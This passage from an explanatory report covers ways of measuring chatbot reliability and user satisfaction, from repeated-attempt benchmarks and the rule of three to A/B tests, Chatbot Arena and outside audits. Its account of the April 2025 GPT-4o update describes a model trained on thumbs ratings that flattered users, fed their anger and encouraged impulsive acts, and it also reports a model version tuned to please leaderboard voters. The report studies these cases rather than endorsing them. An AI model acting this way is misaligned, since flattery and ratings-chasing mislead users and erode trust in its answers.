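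Each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times, without search or other tools. A prompt's score is the probability that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. If *c* of the six attempts are correct, this is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from *n*. Six correct attempts score 1, five score 1/3, four score 1/15, and three or fewer score 0. A family's score is the product of its four prompt scores, and a model's final score is the average over all families. A single mistake in the 24 attempts at a family therefore lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

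The table gives results for five of the models. The middle columns cover four attempts at the same prompt. The last column is the final score, which requires sixteen correct attempts across a family.

| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
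| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still lost credit on families that people find easy, and small differences on one attempt became large ones over sixteen. But the scores fell much less than they would have if errors were independent across attempts. If Claude Fable 5.2 had an independent 93.4% chance of being right on each attempt, it would have got all sixteen right about 34% of the time.

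GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the consistent bot. Its score for solving a prompt at least once is only 0.4 points higher than its score for solving it all four times, so nearly all of its failures came on prompts it got wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a difference of 31 points, is more like the erratic bot. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the lost credit came from prompts a model never got right and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

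Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they solve practically every family at least once. This criterion is lenient, since a model meets it by solving one of a family's four prompts, even if it fails the other three on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's prompt scores suggest that it lacks the ability to solve about 2% of prompts, or at least that asking again will not produce a correct answer.

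The failures clustered in two ways, first by task. Errors in reading images, most often misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on those with images. A returns bot that only reads text would avoid many of these errors, unlike one that accepts photographs of damaged boots.

Failures also clustered on particular versions of a task. Among the twelve best models, most prompt families with any failures had them on just one prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three prompts had 11 failures between them, so a developer who had tested only those three would have thought the task safe.

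Scores also depended on the models' settings. When the researchers had Gemini 4 Carbon do less reasoning before it answered, its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A shop that chooses a cheaper setting therefore cannot rely on scores measured at a more expensive one.

These percentages do not estimate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had gotten wrong during development. This makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original prompts right on a single attempt, less than GPT-6.2 Astra's average over all prompts. No one measured how often a person would get all sixteen attempts right.

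The grading also has a weakness. An LLM judge marked the answers, and a second model reviewed only those marked wrong, finding that about 3% might be acceptable. This review could not reveal leniency, which is the more common fault in LLM judges.

### The rule of three

When a harm is rare, a test may produce no failures. The tester then wants to know how high the failure rate could still be.

Let *p* be the probability of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

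(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: after *n* clean runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in the 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to every practising surgeon.

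If the shoe shop runs 300 test conversations without a forbidden refund, the rule puts the rate below 1%. A bot that granted a forbidden refund in one of every hundred conversations would still pass this test about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that a harm occurs less than once in a million conversations, the shop would need three million test conversations without that harm. Reading them at a minute each would take one person more than 25 years of full-time work.

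Even a rare failure can happen often in a widely used chatbot. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each had one conversation a week, a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations would occur 1,200 times a week. Testing a chatbot 300 times without a failure only rules out rates above 1%, and at 1% the harm would occur 12 million times a week.

The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. Suppose the shop's old bot passed 3,000 runs and its new one has passed 300. The bounds are 0.1% and 1%, but they differ only because the old bot was tested more, and the new bot may well be safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this kind of problem and notes that adding several bounds together makes the total even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) advises analysts to combine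 the test with whatever else they know about the risk, and warns that using deliberately cautious bounds in later decisions can backfire.

The rule also has assumptions that chatbot tests often break. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* lists independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. If the shop asks the consistent bot 30 questions ten times each, it has 300 runs but only 30 independent pieces of evidence, because each repeat gives the same result as the first, so the bound is about 10%. The erratic bot would supply 300 independent results from the same test. A tester who doesn't know which kind of bot she has should count only different questions, unless the bot's errors vary between repeats.

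The runs must also represent the conversations the bot will have in use. A tester who runs three million polite requests for returns learns little about how the bot handles angry customers or people trying to trick it. She also can't assume that she noticed every failure. If an LLM judge catches only 60% of forbidden refunds and finds none in *n* conversations, the upper bound on their rate is 5/*n*, or about 1.7% for the 300 conversations.

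Testers can sometimes use far fewer runs if they know where failures are likely. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, made 82% of its errors when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their method starts with random versions, finds values that often lead to errors and tests those more heavily. It then reduces the weight of each result in proportion to how much it was oversampled. If requests about gift vouchers make up 1% of the shop's traffic but 50% of its tests, each failure on one counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

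In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. It could also distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9%, some of which failed 2.4 times as often as others. But it can only concentrate on failures after finding some, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where errors were too rare. The method also requires a good description of the possible inputs, which is easier to write for a school problem than for everything a customer might type.

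### Stable answers and correct answers

The consistent bot shows that an answer can be stable and wrong. Srivastava and colleagues express the difference mathematically by treating the chatbot as a dynamical system, a system whose next state depends on its recent states and on outside input. The state is the chatbot's latest reply, and the input is the user's message. If *h*(*i*) is the user's message at turn *i*, *s*(*i*) is the chatbot's reply and *m* is the number of earlier turns that still affect the conversation, then

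*s*(*i* + 1) = *F*(*h*(*i*), …, *h*(*i* − *m*), *s*(*i*), …, *s*(*i* − *m*)) + *G*(*e*(*i*))

Here *F* is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply, and *G*(*e*(*i*)) stands for random variation.

Correctness requires a chatbot to reach a set of acceptable replies and then stay in it, and its performance is measured by the share of turns in which its reply is acceptable. Stability concerns whether the same prompt leads to the same reply. In the stronger form, the chatbot gives exactly the same reply each time. In the weaker form, called bounded stability, its replies stay within some distance of one another, which testers can measure by comparing meanings or by asking people. ChatGPT's answers about the capital of Alabama had bounded stability, because it named the same capital each time while the rest of the reply varied.

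Suppose the last day to return the boots is 14 April. A bot that gives this date in ten different wordings is correct and has bounded stability, because its replies vary but stay within the set of correct ones. Another bot might give the right date, then change it when the customer insists that a friend got longer. A test that stopped after the first reply would miss this error. Because each reply depends on earlier ones, testers need to repeat whole conversations as well as single questions.

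*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tests models on Scrum, a method of managing projects. Accuracy varied little between runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 percentage points. According to the paper, a model can still be wrong in the same way each time, for instance by misreading a restrictive word in the question.

Srivastava and colleagues propose the dynamical model as a direction for research and do not fit it to a real chatbot, but it helps explain why faults are hard to reproduce. The equation has one rule *F* and a known set of inputs, whereas in a deployed chatbot both can change within a few days.

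### Reproducing a reported fault

Suppose a customer complains that a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline for a return, but a developer who later asks the same question gets the right one. Random variation between replies may be enough to explain the difference. If the fault occurs in 2% of replies, the developer has to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three (3 / 0.02 = 150).

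Alternatively, the model may have changed. Its supplier can update it without telling the shop or its customers. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A model's name can also stay in use after the model is retired. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left the older model out of their main results.

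The input may differ too, even if the developer copies the customer's words exactly. Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, and the developer's account won't contain the customer's history. A chatbot that searches the web may have found an old returns page on Monday and the corrected page on Thursday.

Asking a chatbot the same questions every day, as the fact-checking charity Full Fact does, can reveal silent changes. GardenBench sends about 100 everyday tasks to a range of models, most of them daily, and a complete run costs about $50. In a trial in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dipped slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the change may have caused the dip.

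The evidence for that is weak, because with one run a day we can't tell whether a score fell because the model changed or by chance. Repeating the whole set several times on the same day would show how much scores normally vary. GardenBench also accepts only exact matches, so a change in wording alone can lower a model's score.

For faults that users report, Srivastava and colleagues recommend software that can record and replay a test session. They point to CoScripter, an older tool that recorded people's steps on websites so that others could repeat them. A useful record for the shoe shop's bot would include the whole conversation, the exact model version and settings, the developer's instructions, any stored memories, and the text of every web page or database entry that the bot used. The developer can then give the bot Monday's version of a web page instead of Thursday's. The record contains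 whatever the customer typed, so the shop has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

If the supplier offers a fixed model version, the shop can test it, release that same version, and rerun its tests before moving to the next. The shop can keep using the version only until the supplier retires it, and goes without improvements in the meantime.

Even with a full record and a fixed version, the chatbot's replies still vary randomly, so the developer has to measure how often the error occurs rather than reproduce a single reply. She might replay Monday's conversation 200 times and see the wrong deadline 12 times. If it does not appear in 200 replays after the repair, the rule of three puts its rate in that conversation below 1.5% with 95% confidence, compared with an observed 6% before.

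Members of the public who report a fault in a general-purpose chatbot can rarely supply such a record. A screenshot shows what the chatbot wrote, but usually not which version wrote it or which memories and web pages were in its input.

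## What users report: satisfaction, preference and trust

Customers can say whether a chatbot helped them even if they don't know which version they used. Companies collect these reports because they cost little to collect and because only customers know what they wanted from the conversation. Companies also use the reports to choose between versions of a chatbot, and AI companies train their models on them. If customers give high ratings for the wrong reasons, the next version may be better at earning high ratings for those same reasons.

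### Scores and questionnaires

The simplest measure is a satisfaction score. After each conversation, the shoe shop asks for a rating from 1 to 5 and reports the share of customers who choose 4 or 5. Many companies also ask customers how likely they are to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The Net Promoter Score, which the consultant Fred Reichheld introduced in 2003, is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. If 50% of the shop's customers answer 9 or 10 and 20% answer 0 to 6, the score is 30. The shop would also score 30 if 30% answered 9 or 10 and everyone else answered 7 or 8, so the score alone doesn't show whether the shop has a large group of unhappy customers.

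Usability questionnaires measure how easy a system is to use. John Brooke's System Usability Scale, from 1996, has ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are positive, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and five are negative. The researcher subtracts 1 from each positive rating, subtracts each negative rating from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5, which gives a score between 0 and 100. A user who gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2 produces a score of 75. A user who gives every statement the same rating always produces a score of 50. None of the statements concerns whether the system's answers are correct, so a chatbot that is pleasant to use but often wrong can score well.

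All these scores depend on who answers. Suppose 1,000 people use the returns bot and 300 give up before the rating form appears. Some of the remaining 700 fill it in, and 80% of those who do are satisfied. If they represent the 700 perfectly and none of the 300 was satisfied, 56% of all users were satisfied.

Ratings also combine customers' opinions of the chatbot and the company. A customer may give the bot a 1 because it correctly applied a returns policy she dislikes. Conversely, Braggaar and colleagues cite research in which customers held the company more responsible than the chatbot for a bad outcome. They add that researchers sometimes use one name for different qualities, or different names for the same quality, so two papers that both report "satisfaction" may have measured different things.

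For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses, mostly through Reddit and professional networks, from people who rated the chatbots they used. The ratings of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable. This is weak evidence that users like them equally, because only about 140 people rated ChatGPT and about 45 rated Claude. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about a point, the survey would probably miss a difference of a third of a point between the true averages for those two.

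The largest gap was between people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT and people who had come to it from a competitor. The first group rated ChatGPT 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference with no obvious connection to quality. Awan and colleagues attribute it to habit. People who started elsewhere may also still prefer their first tool, or may have had more to compare ChatGPT with. When a company compares its score with a rival's, the difference may therefore partly reflect which tools each group of users tried first.

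### PARADISE

A satisfaction score doesn't tell the developer what to fix. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) addressed this in *PARADISE*, a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services. They assume that users are satisfied when a system completes the task at little cost to them, and they estimate how much each part contributes:

performance = *α* · *N*(κ) − Σ *wᵢ* · *N*(*cᵢ*)

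Here κ measures task success. It is the same chance-corrected agreement that testers use to check LLM judges, but it compares the details the system recorded, such as the order number and the shoe size, with those in the instructions given to each test user. Each *cᵢ* is a cost, such as the number of messages or the number of times the user had to correct the system. The function *N* subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts quantities with different units on one scale. The developer asks test users how satisfied they were, then uses regression to find the weights *α* and *wᵢ* that best predict their answers.

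Suppose the shoe shop finds that *α* is 0.5 and the weight for the number of messages is 0.3. Among its test users, κ averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and conversations average 12 messages with a standard deviation of 4. A new version of the bot reaches a κ of 0.80 but needs 18 messages. It is 1 standard deviation above average on success and 1.5 above average on length, so its predicted performance is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.05, where 0 is average. Customers would like the new version only slightly better, because the longer conversations nearly cancel out the benefit of fewer mistakes. If the developer cut conversations back to 12 messages, the predicted performance would rise to 0.5.

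Once the developer has the weights, they can estimate satisfaction with later versions from test conversations, without the questionnaire. The estimate's accuracy depends on the weights, which may change when different customers arrive or when people come to expect more from chatbots. The regression also can't show that shorter conversations would please customers, because the long ones may be those with difficult problems. The method suits returns better than advice. When a person asks whether to leave her job, the developer has no list of details to check and so can't calculate κ.

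*α* may be the most informative part of the formula for deciding whether to trust the bot. If it is close to zero, customers' ratings barely depend on whether the bot did the job, so the shop cannot use those ratings as evidence that it did. This can easily happen when wrong answers take time to come to light. For example, a customer who has just received a friendly message with the wrong return deadline has no reason yet to complain.

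### Thumbs and A/B tests

Many general-purpose chatbots have a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. The users who press these buttons may not be typical. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 replies please users, who press thumbs-up on 1% of them, and the other 3,000 annoy users, who press thumbs-down on 4%. The company receives 70 thumbs up and 120 thumbs down, and might conclude that most users dislike the chatbot, even though 70% of its replies please them.

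An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to a new version or the old one, avoids part of this problem. The company can compare the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, or how often they come back. If users of both versions rate replies for the same reasons, the distortion largely cancels out. With 5,000 ratings per version, a rise in the thumbs-up share from 80% to 82% is larger than the margin of error of about 1.5 points. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore detect quite small differences in what people like within days.

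An A/B test can only detect effects that the company records. If a new version gives worse advice in a more agreeable tone, users may press thumbs-up more often, and those ratings will show that users liked it but not that the advice got worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. For example, a user might write that she treated her sister unfairly, and the chatbot might assure her that she did nothing wrong without knowing what happened.

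OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, reports that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI attributes this to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

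Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a risky reward for training chatbots because people tend to like agreement. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that human raters and the models trained to imitate them more often chose answers that matched the user's opinion. Both sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Before release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update:

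| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off; some worried about tone and style |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's experts had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none explicitly identified it as the problem with this update. The update had good scores, though a few people had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

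The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions included with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users in the A/B test apparently did like the new version, so a larger test would have made OpenAI more confident in releasing it rather than revealing the problem. Neither of the company's accounts gives the size of the test or its results in figures, so outsiders can't tell how strong the preference was. Nor can they tell how much of the fault came from the thumbs signal, since OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment.

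OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence is an expert's impression. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

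OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when users come to regret the advice or tire of the praise, but less if they keep enjoying the responses. Someone who left a job on bad advice may never learn what would have happened if she had stayed, and may remain satisfied with the chatbot.

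### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

Hall and Hart (2026) tested the conflict between enjoyment and benefit more directly in *Does AI encourage lax thinking*. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. The first validated what the participant thought, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions.

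Participants liked the validating bot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging bot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

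A company that asked users only about enjoyment would choose the validating bot, and one that asked only about learning would choose the challenging one. Asking about both revealed the conflict, so the experiment is weaker evidence against self-report than it first seems. The problem arises when a company relies on one question to measure everything it wants to know.

However, Hall and Hart did not show that the challenging bot is better. As Lee points out, they measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, but not whether anyone made a better decision. Each participant had only one conversation, on one kind of topic. Over several months, people might come to trust a bot that argues with them, or they might stop using it. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day may also have good reason to prefer validation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes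 dependence* (2026) provides more serious evidence of harm. In its experiments, people trusted and preferred sycophantic models even though these models distorted their judgement.

### Blind votes and leaderboards

When people know which company made a chatbot, the company's reputation may affect their ratings. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website that removes this influence. Visitors type any request and receive replies from two unnamed models. They see the names only after voting for the better reply or declaring a tie.

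Most pairs of models have met only a limited number of times, so the site needs a way to combine the votes into one ranking. It uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each chatbot *i* has a strength *sᵢ*, and the probability that voters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B is

P(A beats B) = *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B)

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A wins two thirds of its votes against B, and B wins three quarters of its votes against C. Strengths of 6, 3 and 1 fit these results exactly and imply that A would win 6/7 of votes against C, or 86%, even if voters have never compared the two. Leaderboards usually show strengths on a logarithmic scale, like chess ratings, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. A lead of 20 points means winning only about 53%, so a model can rank several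 places above another even when voters like the two almost equally.

Giving each chatbot a single strength assumes that one is better than another overall. Suppose voters prefer A to B on 70% of programming requests but only 40% of requests for letters. If half the requests are about programming and the rest are for letters, A wins 55% of the votes. If only a fifth are about programming, A wins 46% and ranks below B. The ranking therefore depends on what visitors ask, and a user whose needs differ from theirs may be better off with the lower-ranked model.

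Voters also have trouble judging replies that they cannot check. Someone who asks about tax law probably doesn't know the answer, so she may judge the replies by their length, layout and confidence. In 2024 the operators introduced a "style control" that estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and adjusts the ranking to compensate. It can't remove a preference for replies that sound confident or agree with the voter, because it only covers features that a computer can count.

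In April 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues from the AI company Cohere and several universities, criticised the site for letting a few large companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before it released Llama 4. The same companies also received far more of the site's data. By the paper's estimate, Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%. In one experiment, training a model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on a related test.

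Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score, even if the versions are all equally good, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If 27 identical versions each had a random error of about 10 points, the best would on average score about 20 points too high. A 20-point difference amounts to only about three extra votes in a hundred, but it could move a model up several places when the leaders' scores are close.

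The operators replied that any company could submit models for testing, and that it was not unfair for some to submit more than others. They also objected that the paper's simulation treated versions as equally good when they differ, so picking the best version may mean finding a better model. They said it made no sense to publish the scores of unreleased versions, because nobody else could try those models.

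Both sides are partly right. If the site collects new votes on a model after its release, the luck in the earlier result gradually disappears. But a company can still use private tests to fit a model to the voters' taste, and new votes from the same voters won't correct for that. This effect can be large. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, but when the operators added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

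After the Llama 4 case, the operators said they would tighten their rules, but they kept private testing. In August 2025, an image model drew attention on the site under the code name "nano-banana" before Google revealed that it had made the model. The site became a company in 2025, took the name Arena in January 2026, and sells evaluations to the AI companies whose models it ranks. Readers who use the leaderboard should check that the listed model is the exact version available to them, and treat gaps of a few points as ties.

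Even fair ratings of replies don't predict which source people will choose. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe a study in which people rated empathetic messages from AI higher than messages from humans. The same people still preferred to receive empathy from a human, even when its quality was lower.

### Trust scales

Researchers usually measure trust itself with a questionnaire. In a widely used one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), people rate twelve statements about an automated system from 1 to 7. Some statements express confidence in the system and others express suspicion. Researchers often reverse the ratings for the suspicion statements and then average all twelve.

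A high average trust rating shows that people trust the system, but not whether their trust is warranted. To test that, the researcher has to vary the system's quality and check whether trust changes with it, as Jacovi and colleagues propose. If trust averages 5.6 for a bot that is right 90% of the time and 5.4 for a version that is right 60% of the time, customers can hardly tell the two apart, so the 5.6 is poor evidence that their trust in the better bot is warranted.

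Style can affect trust much more than that. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". A conversational manner seemed to weaken people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. A developer who saw trust rise after a change of tone would need to rule out this effect before treating the rise as good news.

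### Population surveys

Opinion polls about chatbots cover whole populations, and their results depend heavily on the exact questions. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% used chatbots, and TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) puts the figure two years earlier at 33%. Later in the year, Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reported on the use of chatbots for election information.

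| What US adults told Pew in 2026 | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| They use AI chatbots | 49% | The Next Web |
| They use ChatGPT | 44% | The Next Web |
| They use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |
| They think AI will harm society | 40% | The Next Web |
| They think AI will benefit society | 16% | TechSpot |
| They distrust companies to manage AI responsibly | 59% | The Next Web |

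With a random sample of this size, chance alone would shift a result by about 1.4 percentage points, but the difference between asking about any use and asking about election information is 41 points. The choice of respondents also matters. Awan and colleagues cite an early 2025 survey of US tech workers in which 91% used LLMs.

None of the questions in the table measures whether people trust what a chatbot tells them. Someone can distrust OpenAI as a company, expect AI to do harm and still believe what ChatGPT says about the boiling point of ethanol. General opinions of AI also reflect concerns that have little to do with whether chatbots' answers are correct. For example, Park (2026), in *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that young adults drove a rise in concern about AI's effects on the environment and education.

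People's opinions of AI can even conflict with how they use it. In Pew's data, young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Yet *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that younger users more often ask chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. The two studies cover different people, so they don't prove that the same young adults both fear AI and defer to it, but they are a reason not to infer from negative poll results that people are being careful. Pyae's survey of frequent users is another, since stated trust had almost no correlation with stated checking.

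People also don't always know how they use chatbots. Cheng and colleagues collected about 140,000 prompts from chat histories donated by 52 participants, and used a tool to find where participants had let the chatbot make a personal judgement for them. Participants were often unaware that they did this, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. Fifty-two volunteers can't represent the public, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about any poll that asks people how much they rely on AI.

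Asking users about errors has a similar weakness. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. The figure depends on users noticing errors. The other 43% may have used better chatbots or asked easier questions, or they may have believed what they read. If chatbots became more accurate while users became better at spotting mistakes, the percentage could stay the same or rise.

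Reporting the effects of advice accurately takes even more self-knowledge. Lee describes a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or psychological counselling, and 17.8% of that group said that they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on the AI's advice. That is about 80 people, or 8% of everyone in the survey. Some of them might have already made the decision and used the chatbot to confirm it, and they can't know what they would have done without it.

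### What users can report reliably

Users are the best source on their own experience. Charles et al. (2026) summarise research on health care and other services which found that using a chatbot instead of a menu or a web form can leave people feeling more comfortable and better understood, an effect that no benchmark could have shown. Users can also report whether they found the bot tiring, whether they had to repeat themselves, and whether the answer dealt with the problem they had, which may differ from the one they typed.

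Free-text comments can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. When Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most, the most common answers were invented facts and refusals to discuss certain topics. The number of complaints doesn't measure how common a fault is, because people can only complain about what they notice, but a single complaint may be enough for a developer to write a new test. OpenAI's expert testers served a similar purpose when they correctly sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update that they couldn't quantify.

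Narrow questions about recent events generally work better than broad ones. Customers can answer "Did you have to contact us again about this return?" from memory, and the shop can check some of the answers against its records. They may answer "Do you trust our assistant?" with an opinion they formed from the news, the logo or the last chatbot they used. If the shop asks a week after the conversation, the customer may also have found out whether the deadline the assistant gave was right.

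The shop can make a question about trust more precise by asking for a number, for example how many of the bot's next ten answers the customer expects to be right. If customers say nine on average, but the bot gets seven out of ten right in tests on similar questions, they trust it too much. The average can also mislead. If half the customers expect ten right answers and half expect four, the average is seven, although every customer is off by three. Even a customer who correctly expects seven may act on the three wrong answers, and the shop can find this out only by looking at what she does with them.

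## Outside audits of chatbots in public use

Users can only guess how often a chatbot will be right. The company that makes it may have measured this, but it decides which results to publish. People who do not work for the company can also measure it by running an audit, a structured test of a chatbot in public use. Broadcasters, consumer groups, fact-checkers and research institutes have published audits. Their headline failure rates range from about 25% of answers to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design.

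### How auditors build a test

An auditor chooses questions, decides what a right answer should contain, asks the chatbot, and has people or software score the replies. The British consumer organisation Which? did this on a small scale in September 2025, asking six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes giving clear warnings. Overall scores ranged from 55 out of 100 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64.

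One question deliberately gave the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure. Overall scores can hide such an error. If the five criteria counted equally, an answer with no marks for accuracy and full marks for everything else would score 80%.

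Auditors can look up the ISA limit, but for many topics they need an expert to write the reference answer. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) had specialists write short accounts of 30 topics in 15 countries, such as caste in India and the health system in Romania. Other specialists then used these accounts to score eight chatbots from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, so no expert marked answers against their own text. The chatbots generally wrote in a neutral, official style but left out details that the experts considered central. On Romania, they described staff shortages and low spending but largely omitted the hospital fires and corruption cases behind much of the public's distrust.

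The auditor also has to decide how to reach the chatbot. An auditor who types questions into the public app or website gets the answers that users get. A developer interface lets software send thousands of questions to a model version the auditor specifies, but it may leave out the web search, instructions and stored memories that the company adds to the public product.

This choice caused a dispute in 2026, after Full Fact used developer interfaces to ask ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims that its fact-checkers were investigating. In five months it logged 39 major errors. Most of the models, for example, accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aeroplane window as real. OpenAI objected that the interface does not give the usual ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had sent links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google objected that the Gemini models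 were out of date, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then Full Fact had published corrections that the chatbot could find.

The 39 errors also don't give an error rate, because Full Fact counted a claim once even if several models got it wrong, and did not report the total number of answers. Its list does show which models made each error. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before Full Fact published its corrections, yet it had the highest overall score in Dragomir and colleagues' study. The two studies tested different versions on different tasks, and a chatbot that summarises Canada's language laws well may still be poor at recognising a fake picture.

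### Journalists' ratings of news answers

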